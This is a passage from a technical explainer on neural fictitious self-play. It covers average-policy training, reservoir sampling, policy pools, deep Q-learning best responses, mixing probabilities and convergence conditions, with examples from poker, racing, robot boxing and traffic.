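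The same formula gives the newest best response's share when it joins an existing average. If it is the tenth best response, its averaging weight is 0.1. In a state that it always reaches and the old average reaches only a tenth of the time, its share is 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1), or about 53%. In a state it never reaches, its share is zero and the old average is unchanged. The zero share matters because a best response can take any action in states it never reaches without losing payoff, and using the same 0.1 weight in every state would mix those arbitrary actions into the average.

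Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, two rounds of betting, one private card per player and one shared card. Both versions computed exact best responses. One gave the newest response the same share in every state, as Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth had proposed in 1996, and the other used reach probabilities to set the share. Over five runs of 400,000 rounds each, the first version was noisy, while every run of the second got much closer to equilibrium.

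All this depends on perfect recall. Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect recall, any random choice among complete plans is equivalent to some policy that randomises separately in each information state. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example where this fails without perfect recall. A player goes left or right twice but has forgotten the first move by the time of the second. The player can toss a coin beforehand to choose between "left, left" and "right, right", so that the two moves always match and each pair is equally likely. No policy that randomises at each move can do this. An averaging network's input therefore has to include the agent's own earlier actions. Heinrich and Silver gave their poker networks the whole betting history.

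### From episodes to a trained network

To apply the formula exactly, a program has to update every information state the player could be in. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) points out that this takes too much computation in large games, which is why fictitious self-play learns the average from samples.

To collect samples, the agent picks a past policy according to its weight at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Policies that often reach a state then supply most of the examples from that state, in the right proportions, without the agent having to calculate reach probabilities. In the card game, the record of the second decision would contain about nine calls for every raise. If the agent picked a new policy at every decision, the record would contain half calls and half raises, the same as the state-by-state average.

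The opponents also influence how often a state comes up. This causes no bias if their strategies are fixed and sometimes take every action, so that no state is missing from the data. In training, however, the opponents are learning too. Suppose their behaviour made a state four times as common when the agent used policy 1 as when it later used policy 2. Policy 1 would then get four times too much weight in that state. Heinrich and colleagues accept this bias. They sample against the opponents' current average policies, which concentrates the data on likely states, and they expect the bias to fade as those averages change more slowly.

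In a small game, the average-policy learner can simply count the actions in each state. NFSP trains a neural network on the stored pairs of states and actions instead, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = average over stored pairs (s, a) of −log Π(s, a)

Π(s, a) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s. Suppose 90% of the stored actions in a state are calls and the rest are raises, and let q be the network's probability of calling. The average loss in that state is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q). It is lowest where 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so q = 0.9. The loss there is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.47 at q = 0.99, where the few raises add a lot to the loss because the network gives them so little probability. The same calculation works for any number of actions, so a network that minimises the loss reproduces the stored frequencies, which are the average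 policy.

A real network only approximates this, because it uses the same parameters for all states. States with few examples add little to the total loss, so the fit tends to be worst there. But the network can produce a sensible estimate for states it has never seen, which a table of counts can't do.

Other losses also work. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) stores the probability of every action in each state and minimises the squared error, which is also lowest at the average. This removes some noise if the policies randomise a lot, but it would make little difference in NFSP, whose best responses take a single action in each state apart from occasional exploration.

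### Why agents store only their best responses

NFSP trains the average policy only on episodes in which the agent played its best response. If it also stored the episodes in which the agent played its average policy, and the agent played its best response a tenth of the time, nine tenths of the new data would come from the average policy itself. Each new best response would then move the average only a tenth as far as it should. In a one-step game, the untrained network's random behaviour would still make up about 23% of the average after a million episodes, even if the network always matched the stored data perfectly. A real network would also be trained on its own past mistakes.

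Heinrich and colleagues describe a case where episodes from the average policy are useful. An agent that builds a new data set in every round can include them, provided that the newest best response supplies exactly its proper share of the episodes. The restriction on these episodes applies when the agent keeps adding to an old record.

The stored actions also include the random ones that NFSP's best-response learner takes to explore. In Leduc poker, the learner's exploration rate started at 0.06 and fell towards zero, so the average policy contained few random actions.

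### Reservoir sampling

Training soon produces more pairs than the memory can hold, so the agent has to choose which to keep. If it always discards the oldest, it averages only its recent behaviour. Reservoir sampling gives every pair the same chance of being in the memory, however old it is.

Take a memory with three slots. The first three pairs fill it. When the nth pair arrives after that, the program draws a whole number from 1 to n. If the number is 1, 2 or 3, the new pair replaces the one in that slot. Otherwise the program discards the new pair. One possible run looks like this:

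| Arriving pair | Number drawn | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | – | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| 4th | 2 (out of 4) | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| 5th | 5 (out of 5) | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| 6th | 1 (out of 6) | 6th | 4th | 3rd |
| 7th | 4 (out of 7) | 6th | 4th | 3rd |

The fourth pair has a 3/4 chance of getting in. Each of the first three loses its slot with probability 1/4, so it also has a 3/4 chance of remaining. The fifth pair gets in with probability 3/5, and each earlier pair is still present with probability 3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5. With K slots, every pair seen so far has a K/n chance of being in the memory after n arrivals. An old best response therefore counts as much as a new one, just as it does with an averaging weight of 1/k. *RoboStriker* (2026), a system for humanoid boxing robots, fills the memory of its average policy by the same rule.

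Heinrich and Silver tested how much this matters in Leduc poker, using a memory with room for two million pairs. Training diverged when they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent pairs. Fictitious play is steadied by an average that moves more slowly as training goes on, but with a window the average can move as fast late in training as early on. A window with only one item would bring back the endless loop in matching pennies.

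They also tried a compromise, exponentially averaged reservoir sampling, in which a new pair's chance of being stored never falls below a fixed minimum. The memory then gives more weight to recent behaviour but keeps some older examples. This made performance noisy in Leduc poker, but they still used it for the much larger game of limit Texas hold'em, with 30 million slots and a minimum chance of 0.25. With those settings, the minimum takes effect after 120 million pairs, and from then on a stored pair lasts for another 120 million arrivals on average.

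This amounts to a constant averaging weight. When Heinrich and Silver tried constant weights in exact fictitious play, exploitability levelled off instead of diverging, and smaller weights gave a slower start but a better final result. So a long, fading memory may be a reasonable choice if the early best responses were very poor and forgetting them would help. In a game as small as Leduc poker, the plain reservoir worked better.

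### Keeping a pool of past policies

An agent does not need an averaging network if it saves copies of its past best responses and picks one at random for each game. *DREAM* (2020) notes that this is mathematically equivalent to playing the average policy. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses this method in its simplest implementation and describes the supervised learner as a more complicated alternative that saves storage.

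The best evidence for pools comes from counterfactual regret minimisation, which also needs an average policy at the end. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) trains a network to approximate this policy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) replaced that network with a pool and left everything else unchanged, so any difference had to come from the averaging. The pool gave lower exploitability in Leduc poker, even though the test favoured the averaging network by using very large networks and memories for such a small game. The pool had to be complete, however, because performance got worse when Steinberger kept only a random sample of the copies, chosen by reservoir sampling.

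Storage is often manageable. Steinberger calculates that 25,000 copies of a network with under 100,000 parameters would need about 10 gigabytes. Heinrich and Silver's hold'em network had about 1.9 million parameters, so the same number of copies would take nearly 190 gigabytes. To find the action probabilities in a particular state from a pool, the program has to query every copy, work out how likely each was to reach that state and apply the averaging formula. Steinberger says this typically takes a few seconds in poker, whereas a single network gives the probabilities at once. Because the best response in NFSP changes continuously, the agent can only save it at intervals, and each copy has to represent a stretch of training.

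*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that recent work often samples opponents from a pool in this way, and describes two variants. "δ-uniform" self-play draws only from the most recent part of the pool. With δ = 0.5 and 100 saved policies, it draws from the latest 50. This part grows during training, unlike a fixed-size sliding window. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks some opponents more often than others, for example those the current policy has trouble beating. This can focus training on the agent's weaknesses, but the agent no longer responds to the others' average behaviour, so the convergence theorems for fictitious play don't cover it.

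In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policies are written instructions, and a language model summarises each player's past instructions into one text. The other players then respond to the summaries. This needs no training, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that old and new policies get equal weight, so the summary is only loosely an average.

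### Giving good experiences more weight

Equal weights can be a problem in cooperative tasks where success is rare. *On Solving Cooperative MARL Problems with a Few Good Experiences* (Kumar and Varakantham, 2020) studies teams that put out fires or rescue people and receive a reward only when they complete a task. An agent may happen to do the right thing in a handful of episodes, but its average policy then mostly reflects the thousands of unsuccessful ones.

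They compare this to estimating the bias of a coin. If 700 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the standard method puts the probability of heads at 0.7, which is wrong if the sample wasn't representative. The comparison is a bit misleading, because an average policy is meant to describe what the agent did, and the record does that correctly. Their practical point is still good, because an accurate average can be a poor policy for a team, as in the example of the two drivers who choose a road by tossing a coin.

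Their agents keep an extra memory for episodes in which the team's total reward equals or beats the best so far. When the team sets a new record, they empty this memory and start again. The average-policy network then has a second loss:

extra loss = average over the extra memory of −log Π(s, a) × max(0, R − V(s))

R is the reward the agent collected from that point to the end of the episode, and V(s) is the reward it currently expects from state s. An action counts for more if it turned out better than expected. Kumar and Varakantham work out that this changes the averaging weight from 1/(t + 1) to (1 + Γ)/(t + 1), where Γ is the last factor in the loss. For instance, with t = 99 and Γ = 4, the newest response gets a weight of 5% instead of 1%. They argue that Leslie and Collins's convergence conditions still hold because this weight also shrinks to zero. However, they present the argument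 as an intuition, and it is exact only if V doesn't depend on the policy.

Γ is in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes how the agent averages. Its value differs between actions, so the result no longer corresponds to picking a whole past policy by weight. It also gives extra weight to lucky outcomes. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, a gamble earns 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, and the agent expects 1. The gamble averages only 0.5, but its wins get a weight of 9, while the safe action gets no extra weight. The test on the team's total reward makes sense when all agents want the same thing, but in a game with conflicting interests, a good result for one agent may only mean that its opponent played badly.

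### Modelling oneself or modelling the opponents

So far each agent has learned a model of its own behaviour. It could instead learn a model of each opponent. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), presents this as the general form of NFSP. Agent i trains a network to predict agent j's actions from what agent i itself can see, with the same cross-entropy loss, on a record of everybody's past play. It also learns the value of each combination of actions. To choose an action, it averages these values over the opponents' predicted actions:

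value(aᵢ) = sum over a₋ᵢ of Q(h, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × product over j of π̄ⱼ(aⱼ | h)

Here h is the history agent i has observed, and π̄ⱼ is agent i's model of agent j. Murphy treats learning only one's own average strategy as a shortcut for two-player zero-sum games.

A general-sum game doesn't require separate opponent models in NFSP, because every agent learns its own average strategy and plays it most of the time, so the others face that average during play. This holds whatever the payoffs or the number of players. Kumar and Varakantham's experiments had teams of up to ten agents, none of which modelled the others. The agents shared one average-policy network, which received each agent's number as an input.

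Modelling oneself also requires far fewer models. With 200 agents, it takes at most 200, while a separate model of every other agent would take 200 × 199 = 39,800. The values of joint actions add to the computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Murphy suggests estimating the sum from random samples when there are too many to add up.

Opponent models are useful when somebody else controls the opponents, such as human players or another company's software. The agent can't ask those opponents to play a learned average, so it has to estimate their average behaviour from the actions it observes. Neither approach captures opponents whose actions are linked, like those of the two drivers who always collided, because both treat the opponents' choices as independent. In mean-field games, which treat a very large population as a single distribution,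 fictitious play averages that distribution directly. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) warns that a policy recovered from the averaged distribution may not reproduce it.

### How errors in the average show

Errors in a player's average policy affect every player, because the other agents learn to respond to behaviour that never happened. These errors also become more serious as training goes on. Heinrich and colleagues express an error in updating the average at round k as an equivalent error, k times as large, in the newest best response. At round 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the average is equivalent to an error of 10 in the newest response, even though probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The convergence theorem allows for errors that cancel out or die away, but not for a persistent bias in the network.

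Some error is unavoidable. Steinberger proved that a limited memory can misrepresent the average even if the network fits the stored data perfectly. If a state accounts for one in 20,000 stored pairs, a memory of two million holds about 100 examples of it, and the estimate for an action with a true frequency of 0.5 will typically be off by about 0.05. Approximation also slows convergence. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in matching pennies, exact fictitious play converged within 200 iterations while NFSP needed more than 3,000.

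When the network learns the average strategy poorly, exploitability usually stops falling while it is still well above zero. A weak best-response learner or a game that cycles can cause the same thing, so the average should be tested separately. One way is to save some past best responses during training and compare the pool's exploitability with the network's. If the pool is clearly less exploitable, the averaging is at fault. A quicker check is to compare the network's action probabilities with the stored frequencies in common states. If they agree well but a best response keeps winning in rare states, this suggests that the network has too few examples of those states.

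Small probabilities on bad actions can also add up. In limit hold'em, Heinrich and Silver's average policy lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against SmooCT, a strong poker program. When the agent always took that policy's most likely action, it lost about 20. This may mean that the average still contained poor actions from early in training, or that the network gave poor actions too much probability. However, always taking the most likely action is risky in games where players need to randomise.

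## Training the best response by reinforcement learning

An average policy can only be as good as the best responses it averages. In fictitious self-play, each agent learns them by reinforcement learning, which was designed for a single agent in an environment that doesn't learn.

### Why single-agent methods apply

If the other players' policies are fixed, their choices are another source of chance, like the shuffle of the cards. An opponent who sees the card player of the previous section stay in should expect that player's average policy to call with probability 0.9 and raise with probability 0.1. These probabilities are the same in every game, so the opponent faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are its own information states. Perfect recall matters here too, because earlier moves are evidence about the other player's cards and about which past policy it is following.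 *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) accordingly describes fictitious play in reinforcement learning terms as a greedy response to the opponents' recorded behaviour.

During training the other policies do change, but the averages change less and less. Heinrich and colleagues worked out in 2015 how much this matters, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking*, restate the result. Suppose a player's response earns at most d less than the best response to the opponent's current average. Once the opponent has added its newest response with averaging weight α, the shortfall is at most

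(1 − α) × d + α × R

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. With d = 0.05 and R = 2, the shortfall can grow to about 0.07 at round 100, but only to 0.052 at round 1,000. The learner can therefore keep its network from one round to the next and make small corrections.

The result is stated for two-player zero-sum games, but the same reasoning works for any two-player game. The guarantee is much weaker with many players. If 200 agents all use an averaging weight of 0.001, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the other 199 draws its newest response in a given game, and this probability replaces α in the formula. The real effect may be far smaller in a game like traffic, where one driver hardly affects another's journey, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

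### The deep Q-learning update

The best-response learner in NFSP is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes an information state as input and estimates the value of every action. The agent stores each step of play as a transition (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Training then minimises

loss = average over stored transitions of [r + max over b of Q′(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]²

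This is the square of the Q-learning correction from the first section, with a discount factor of 1. Suppose a call earns no immediate reward and leads to a state where the best action is worth 1.5, but the network's estimate for the call is 1.1. The target is 1.5 and the error is 0.4, so the update raises the estimate. If the call ends the game, the target is the reward alone.

Q′ is the target network, an older copy of Q. If one network produced both the estimate and the target, each correction would also move the target, and errors could compound. Heinrich and Silver refreshed the copy every 300 updates in Leduc poker and every 1,000 in limit hold'em. With two updates per 128 steps of play, the Leduc target stayed fixed for 19,200 steps at a time. The Q-network's learning rate was 0.1, compared with 0.005 for the average-policy network.

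Heinrich and Silver made the exploration rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so it halved each time the number of iterations quadrupled. Playing episodes with the average policy also helps with exploration, since these episodes visit states that the current best response would avoid.

### Stale data

Off-policy learning matters because most of the stored transitions come from the agent's average policy, which plays nine episodes out of ten when η is 0.1. If the average policy raises and then folds on its next turn, when calling would have been better, the transition still records what the raise led to, and the target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent did. A method that can only learn about the policy that produced the data would have to discard or correct most of these episodes.

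Off-policy learning doesn't help when the opponents have changed, because their behaviour determines which state follows an action. Suppose a bluff wins 2 if the opponent folds and loses 1 otherwise. Early in training the opponent folds 60% of the time, so a bluff is worth 0.8 on average. Later it folds only 30% of the time, and a bluff loses 0.1 on average. If half the stored bluffs are old and half are new, the average folding rate in the data is 45%, so the learner values the bluff at 0.35 and keeps bluffing at a loss.

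NFSP stores the transitions used to train the best response in a circular memory, which overwrites the oldest entry when it is full. Heinrich and Silver gave this memory room for 200,000 transitions in Leduc poker and 600,000 in hold'em. The average policy has to represent the agent's whole history, so its learner uses a separate memory filled by reservoir sampling, which was ten times as large in Leduc and fifty times as large in hold'em. The best response has to fit the opponents' current behaviour, which already reflects their history because they mostly play their average policies. If its transitions were also kept in a reservoir, they would include play against older average policies from every earlier stage of training, and the best response would lag behind. A very small memory, however, would contain too few examples of rare states.

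### What an approximate best response costs

A trained network rarely finds an exact best response. Leslie and Collins's theorem allows for this if the shortfall shrinks to zero over time. Otherwise, the average policies can stop improving. Suppose each learner accepts any response within 0.1 of the best, and each player could gain 0.1 by switching from its average policy to a best response. Each player's average policy is then an acceptable response, and adding it to the average changes nothing, so exploitability can stay at 0.1 forever.

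In a potential game, the earlier argument about the rise of Φ shows where progress can stop. A player whose response falls short by dᵢ gains gᵢ − dᵢ and not gᵢ, so at round k the potential changes by at least

(1/k) × [(g₁ − d₁) + … + (gₙ − dₙ)] − c/k²

Φ can't rise forever, so exploitability must repeatedly fall to about the average shortfall or below. The formula gives no stronger guarantee.

Procedures without averaging need more accurate responses. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) models vehicles at a junction without traffic lights, with one vehicle updating its plan at a time. Its convergence argument assumes that the errors over all updates have a finite sum. This holds if the error at update k shrinks as 1/k², but not if it shrinks as 1/k. Fictitious play can tolerate errors of 1/k because the kth response enters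 the average with a weight of 1/k.

For two-player games in general, *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives a bound that doesn't require convergence. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and best responses that fall short by at most d, the average policies after T rounds form an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε ≤ (T + 1)/(2T) + d/2

The proof doesn't require a zero-sum game, but the first term of the bound is always at least one half. Even with perfect best responses, the bound therefore allows a player to gain half the payoff range by deviating.

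In an appendix, Heinrich and Silver tested the effect of errors in the best response. They added noise to exact fictitious play, which works out a best response backwards from the end of the game. At each decision, with a fixed probability, the program passed back the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise made the results worse, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried.

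This result is reassuring about random errors, which partly cancel out from round to round. But a neural network may misjudge the same rare situation in every round, and averaging can't correct that. The experiment also left out NFSP's networks and memories, so it doesn't show how well the full method tolerates errors.

### Search and regret

Deep Q-learning bases its targets on its own estimates of later values, which are poor early in training. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* replaces it with tree search. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations of the game, each time following the action with the highest

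Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the action's average result so far, and P is a network's initial estimate of how good the action is. N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for promising actions that the search has rarely tried. Each action's share of the visits is its probability in the improved policy. The network then learns from these probabilities and from the final results of games.

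On a 4-by-4 Othello board, this version approached an equilibrium, while the exploitability of ordinary NFSP went up and down. The paper attributes this instability to deep Q-learning, but its settings may be partly responsible. The Q-learner had a memory of 4 million transitions and the average policy had one of 400,000, whereas Heinrich and Silver made the average policy's memory larger. With such a large memory, the Q-learner may have been training on stale data. Search also needs a program that can simulate the game, which is easier in Othello because it has no hidden information.

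The same paper also tested a version that kept deep Q-learning but ran several copies of the game in parallel. In simplified Leduc poker, it reached an exploitability of about 0.64 in two hours, compared with 0.75 for ordinary NFSP. Both are far above the 0.06 that Heinrich and Silver reported for the standard game.

Chen and colleagues replaced the best response with regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their advantage, meaning how much better they would have done than the current policy. If three actions have advantages of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while a best response would always play the first. Exploitability fell faster than with NFSP in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and noughts and crosses.

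Their direct matches are harder to interpret. In Leduc poker, the new agent lost 0.01 per hand on average when it went first and won 0.15 when it went second. In noughts and crosses, it won 67.4% of games against NFSP when it moved second. A competent first player never loses that game, so the NFSP agent must have been badly trained.

Regret matching also changes what the method computes in general-sum games. If the regrets vanish, joint play is only guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and the players' separate average policies may not form an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies still approach a Nash equilibrium if the regrets vanish.

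### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agents can't play new games, for instance because one of the players is human and no simulator exists. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* reuses old games, changing how often the learner samples each transition so that the data resembles play against the opponent's current average policy. If the opponent raised 20% of the time in the data and its average policy now raises 40% of the time, the learner samples the raises twice as often. In longer games, the sampling weight also depends on the opponent's earlier actions.

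Training on a fixed dataset can't supply actions missing from the data. The paper illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player has a second kind of rock. The data includes this action only against scissors, so it seems to win every time. Ordinary deep Q-learning always chooses it and would lose to an opponent who plays paper. The paper instead uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions with little data. In Leduc poker, deep Q-learning again learned a highly exploitable policy, while conservative Q-learning and two other methods designed for fixed datasets did much better.

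The method also worked with a real robot arm, which defended three baskets against a human throwing a ball. Training used 200 recorded throws, 150 of them with the robot moving at random. Against 20 new throws at each basket, the robot saved 82% on average and 75% at its weakest basket. When trained with conservative Q-learning but without fictitious play, it saved 68% on average and 40% at its weakest basket. With so few throws, the exact percentages are uncertain. In the recorded data, 28% of throws missed all the baskets, but the simulated thrower learned to miss only 4% of the time, so the robot trained against a better opponent than the one in the data.

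### Racing cars and boxing robots

Deep Q-learning compares the values of all available actions, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or joint positions. Two recent systems use other learning algorithms for these actions. Both were tested in contests between two sides, not in general-sum games with many independent learners.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in a series of small steps. Many standard policies choose actions clustered around a single value. If a driver can overtake on the left or the right, such a policy may settle on one side or aim for the middle. A diffusion policy can represent both options. The policy learns to reproduce stored actions that have been shifted slightly in the direction that raises their estimated value. *DiffFP* has no average-policy network, because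 it draws opponents by weight from a pool of past best responses.

The baselines used the same fictitious play procedure but learned the best response with other methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of the best-response learner. In races that began with the attacker behind, DiffFP caught up or overtook in 12 of 20 trials and crashed in 1. QSM, another method that generates actions from noise, did so in 3 and crashed in 4. With several unfamiliar cars on the track, DiffFP crashed in 4 of 20 trials and QSM in 11.

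The results were less clear in a game of tag, where three pursuers chase one evader. DiffFP evaded QSM's pursuers in 64 of 100 games, but QSM evaded DiffFP's in 68, so QSM was slightly ahead overall. The pursuers trained centrally as a team, which makes this close to a two-player game. Karthikeyan and Pant describe the race as general-sum, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the track, although their formal set-up is a two-player zero-sum game.

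*RoboStriker* trains humanoid robots to box. It learns best responses with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected but limits how far the policy can move in one update. Controlling 29 joints directly mostly makes the robot fall over, so the system first learns to imitate about 14 minutes of recorded human boxing and its mirror images. It then compresses these movements into codes of 32 numbers, and a separate network turns each code into joint positions. After practising on an opponent that stands still, the robots train against each other by choosing codes.

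The complete system won most of its simulated bouts against every alternative, with 81,920 bouts per pairing:

| Opponent | Bouts won by the complete system |
|---|---|
| Trained against a pool of past policies, without an average-policy network | 68.5% |
| Trained against the latest policy only | 76.2% |
| Complete system without the reward for human-like movement | 82.4% |
| PPO against a fixed opponent | 84.5% |
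| Direct joint control, with the reward for human-like movement | 92.5% |
| Self-play without the practice stage | 98.5% |
| Direct joint control | 100% |

The system gained most from the compressed movements and the practice stage. Its advantage over the other forms of self-play was smaller but still clear. The policies also ran on two real robots, though without reported win rates.

The results are weaker evidence about fictitious self-play than they seem. The paper doesn't report exploitability, and beating seven particular opponents doesn't show that a policy is close to equilibrium. In the pseudo-code, each robot chooses between its two policies at every control step, 50 times a second, whereas NFSP chooses once per episode. PPO also receives the steps taken by both policies, although it is designed to learn from steps taken by the current version of the policy it is training. The average-policy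 network learns the mean of the stored codes. If past best responses used a left punch half the time and a right punch half the time, the mean may be a movement that none of them used.

According to an appendix to the first version, from February 2026, the distance from equilibrium falls to the average error of the best responses, plus a term of order (log T)/T that disappears with training. That rate is too optimistic, because fictitious play converges more slowly even in matching pennies with exact best responses.

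### When nobody finds the better reply

A weak best-response learner can make a bad average policy look like an equilibrium. If no agent finds a profitable deviation, no new behaviour enters the average policies, and they stabilise. Exploitability estimated with the same learner will also be low, because the learner misses the same deviation.

Karthikeyan and Pant saw something like this in their races. Two standard learners for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC, appeared to converge when judged by exploitability, but the TD3 cars often drove in circles without making progress and the SAC cars frequently left the track. A car that followed the road should have beaten an opponent going in circles, so the low exploitability estimates more likely reflect the limits of the learners than an equilibrium.

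Even a separately trained opponent gives only a lower bound on what a player could gain. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used deep Q-learning to train opponents against frozen versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, these opponents won only about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly. The paper notes that a better opponent might win more.

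It therefore helps to freeze the average policies and train a new best response with a different algorithm, more computation and more exploration than the original learner used. Simple hand-written policies are also worth trying. If any of these policies gets a higher payoff than the player's average policy, the average policies are not an equilibrium, even if the training curves are steady.

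## Setting the mixing probability and its decay

The mixing probability η sets how often an agent with both learners plays each policy. It determines how much data the average-policy learner gets and what behaviour the other agents learn to respond to.

### The full training loop

In NFSP, all agents run the following loop at the same time:

1. Before training, the agent creates a Q-network and an average-policy network with random parameters, and copies the Q-network to make the target network. It also sets up two empty memories, a circular one for transitions and a reservoir for its own best-response actions.
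2. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses a policy at random. With probability η, it plays the whole episode by its best response, which takes the action with the highest Q-value apart from occasional random actions. Otherwise it plays the episode by its average policy.
3. When it has to act, the agent observes its information state, takes an action, receives a reward and observes its next information state.
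4. It stores this transition in the circular memory, whichever policy it is playing.
5. If it is playing its best response, it also offers the state and the action to the reservoir.
6. At regular intervals, it trains the Q-network on random transitions from the circular memory and the average-policy network on random pairs from the reservoir.
7. After a set number of updates, it copies the Q-network to the target network again.
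8. It repeats steps 3 to 7 until the episode ends, then returns to step 2.

The average-policy network is the final output of training. Each agent chooses independently in step 2, so with two players and η = 0.1, both play their average policies in 81% of episodes, exactly one plays its best response in 18%, and both play best responses in 1%.

### What goes wrong at the extremes

Agents have to mix their two policies, for the reasons given in the first section. If η is 0, step 5 never happens, so the average-policy network keeps its random initial policy and each Q-network learns a good response to opponents who play at random.

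If η is 1, the agents chase each other's latest policies. Suppose 200 drivers choose between two identical roads, and their average policies split them evenly. Road A has been slightly emptier for a while, so every driver's best response is now road A. The expected traffic depends on η:

| η | Cars on road A | Cars on road B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 99 |

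Road B is now faster, so the best responses switch to B and the numbers of drivers on the two roads reverse. A small η makes the swings smaller but doesn't stop the switching. With η = 0.1, about 20 drivers change roads together while the other 180 stay evenly split, and each driver still adds to its reservoir in one episode out of ten.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The mixing probability, the averaging weight and the exploration rate are all numbers between 0 and 1, and they all involve choosing between policies or actions. In Heinrich and Silver's experiments with NFSP, they behave differently during training:

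| | What it controls | In Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixing probability (η)** | How often an agent plays its best response | Stays at 0.1 |
| **Averaging weight (α)** | How much the newest best response counts in the average policy | About 0.001 after 10,000 episodes and 0.00001 after a million |
| **Exploration rate** | How often the best response takes a random action | Starts at 0.06 and falls towards zero |

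NFSP does not set α directly. Reservoir sampling gives every best-response episode equal weight, so α falls as these episodes accumulate. After a million episodes with η = 0.1, an agent has played about 100,000 best-response episodes, so the newest one has a weight of about 1/100,000.

The average policy moves towards the best response at about the same speed for any constant η. After t episodes, the agent has played its best response about ηt times, so a new best-response episode has a weight of about 1/(ηt) in the average. The agent plays such an episode with probability η, so the average moves by about η × 1/(ηt) = 1/t per episode. With a smaller η, the average is based on fewer examples, so it is noisier.

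Papers often use the same symbol for the averaging weight and the mixing probability. Chen and colleagues write α both for a weight that shrinks as 1/(t + 1) and for the fixed probability of playing the best response. Kumar and Varakantham use η for the averaging weight in their theory, where η = 1/(t + 1), and for the mixing probability in their experiments, where η = 0.2. Using 1/(t + 1) as the mixing probability in step 2 of the loop would give a very different algorithm.

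The exploration rate interacts with η because NFSP agents only explore in best-response episodes. Kumar and Varakantham used η = 0.2 and an initial exploration rate of 0.5, so that exploration made up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all actions, as in the other methods they compared. But this made half of the actions in the early best-response episodes random. Those episodes train the average policy, so a high exploration rate early in training can leave many random actions in it. They multiplied the rate by 0.98 every 500 iterations, so it took about 57,000 iterations to fall to 0.05.

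### Conditions on the averaging weight

Generalised weakened fictitious play, the version of fictitious play that Leslie and Collins analysed in 2006, updates each player's average as follows:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × (approximate best response + error)

Heinrich and colleagues list the conditions under which the averages still approach equilibrium in every game with the fictitious play property.

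**α must tend to zero.** Suppose both players in matching pennies have reached an average of one half. If α stays at 0.1, the next best response moves a player's share of heads to 0.55 or 0.45, and later jumps don't get smaller. This fits Heinrich and Silver's finding, described earlier, that exploitability levels off with constant weights. At α = 1 there is no averaging, and each player responds to the other's latest policy, which did not approach an equilibrium in their poker test.

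**The sum of all the α's must be infinite.** Otherwise the initial policy keeps a share of the average however long the players train, even if it is a bad policy. With α = 1/k² from the second round onwards, that share tends to (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × …, which equals one half. With α = 1/k, the share after k rounds is 1/k, which tends to zero.

**The payoff players lose by using approximate best responses must tend to zero.** If players accept responses that are 0.1 worse than the best, exploitability can stay at 0.1 forever, as the previous section showed.

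**The errors in the average must cancel out or shrink to zero.** Over any stretch of rounds whose weights α add up to no more than some fixed amount, the weighted sum of the errors must tend to zero as the stretch starts later. With α = 1/k, the weights from round 1,000 to round 2,000 add up to about 0.69, and so do those from round one million to round two million. Later stretches therefore give random errors more rounds in which to cancel out, but a constant bias never cancels out.

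Ordinary fictitious play, with α = 1/k, meets all four conditions, but other choices are also suitable. The weights 1/√k also tend to zero and have an infinite sum. After 10,000 rounds, they give the newest response a weight of 1% instead of 0.01%, so poor early responses fade from the average sooner, but the average is noisier.

NFSP with a plain reservoir meets the two conditions on α if training continues indefinitely. But a fixed η makes the condition on the best responses harder to meet, because the agents learn to respond to a mixture instead of to the averages.

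### Responding to where the averages are heading

Write π for an opponent's average policy and β for its current best response. The agent then faces the mixture

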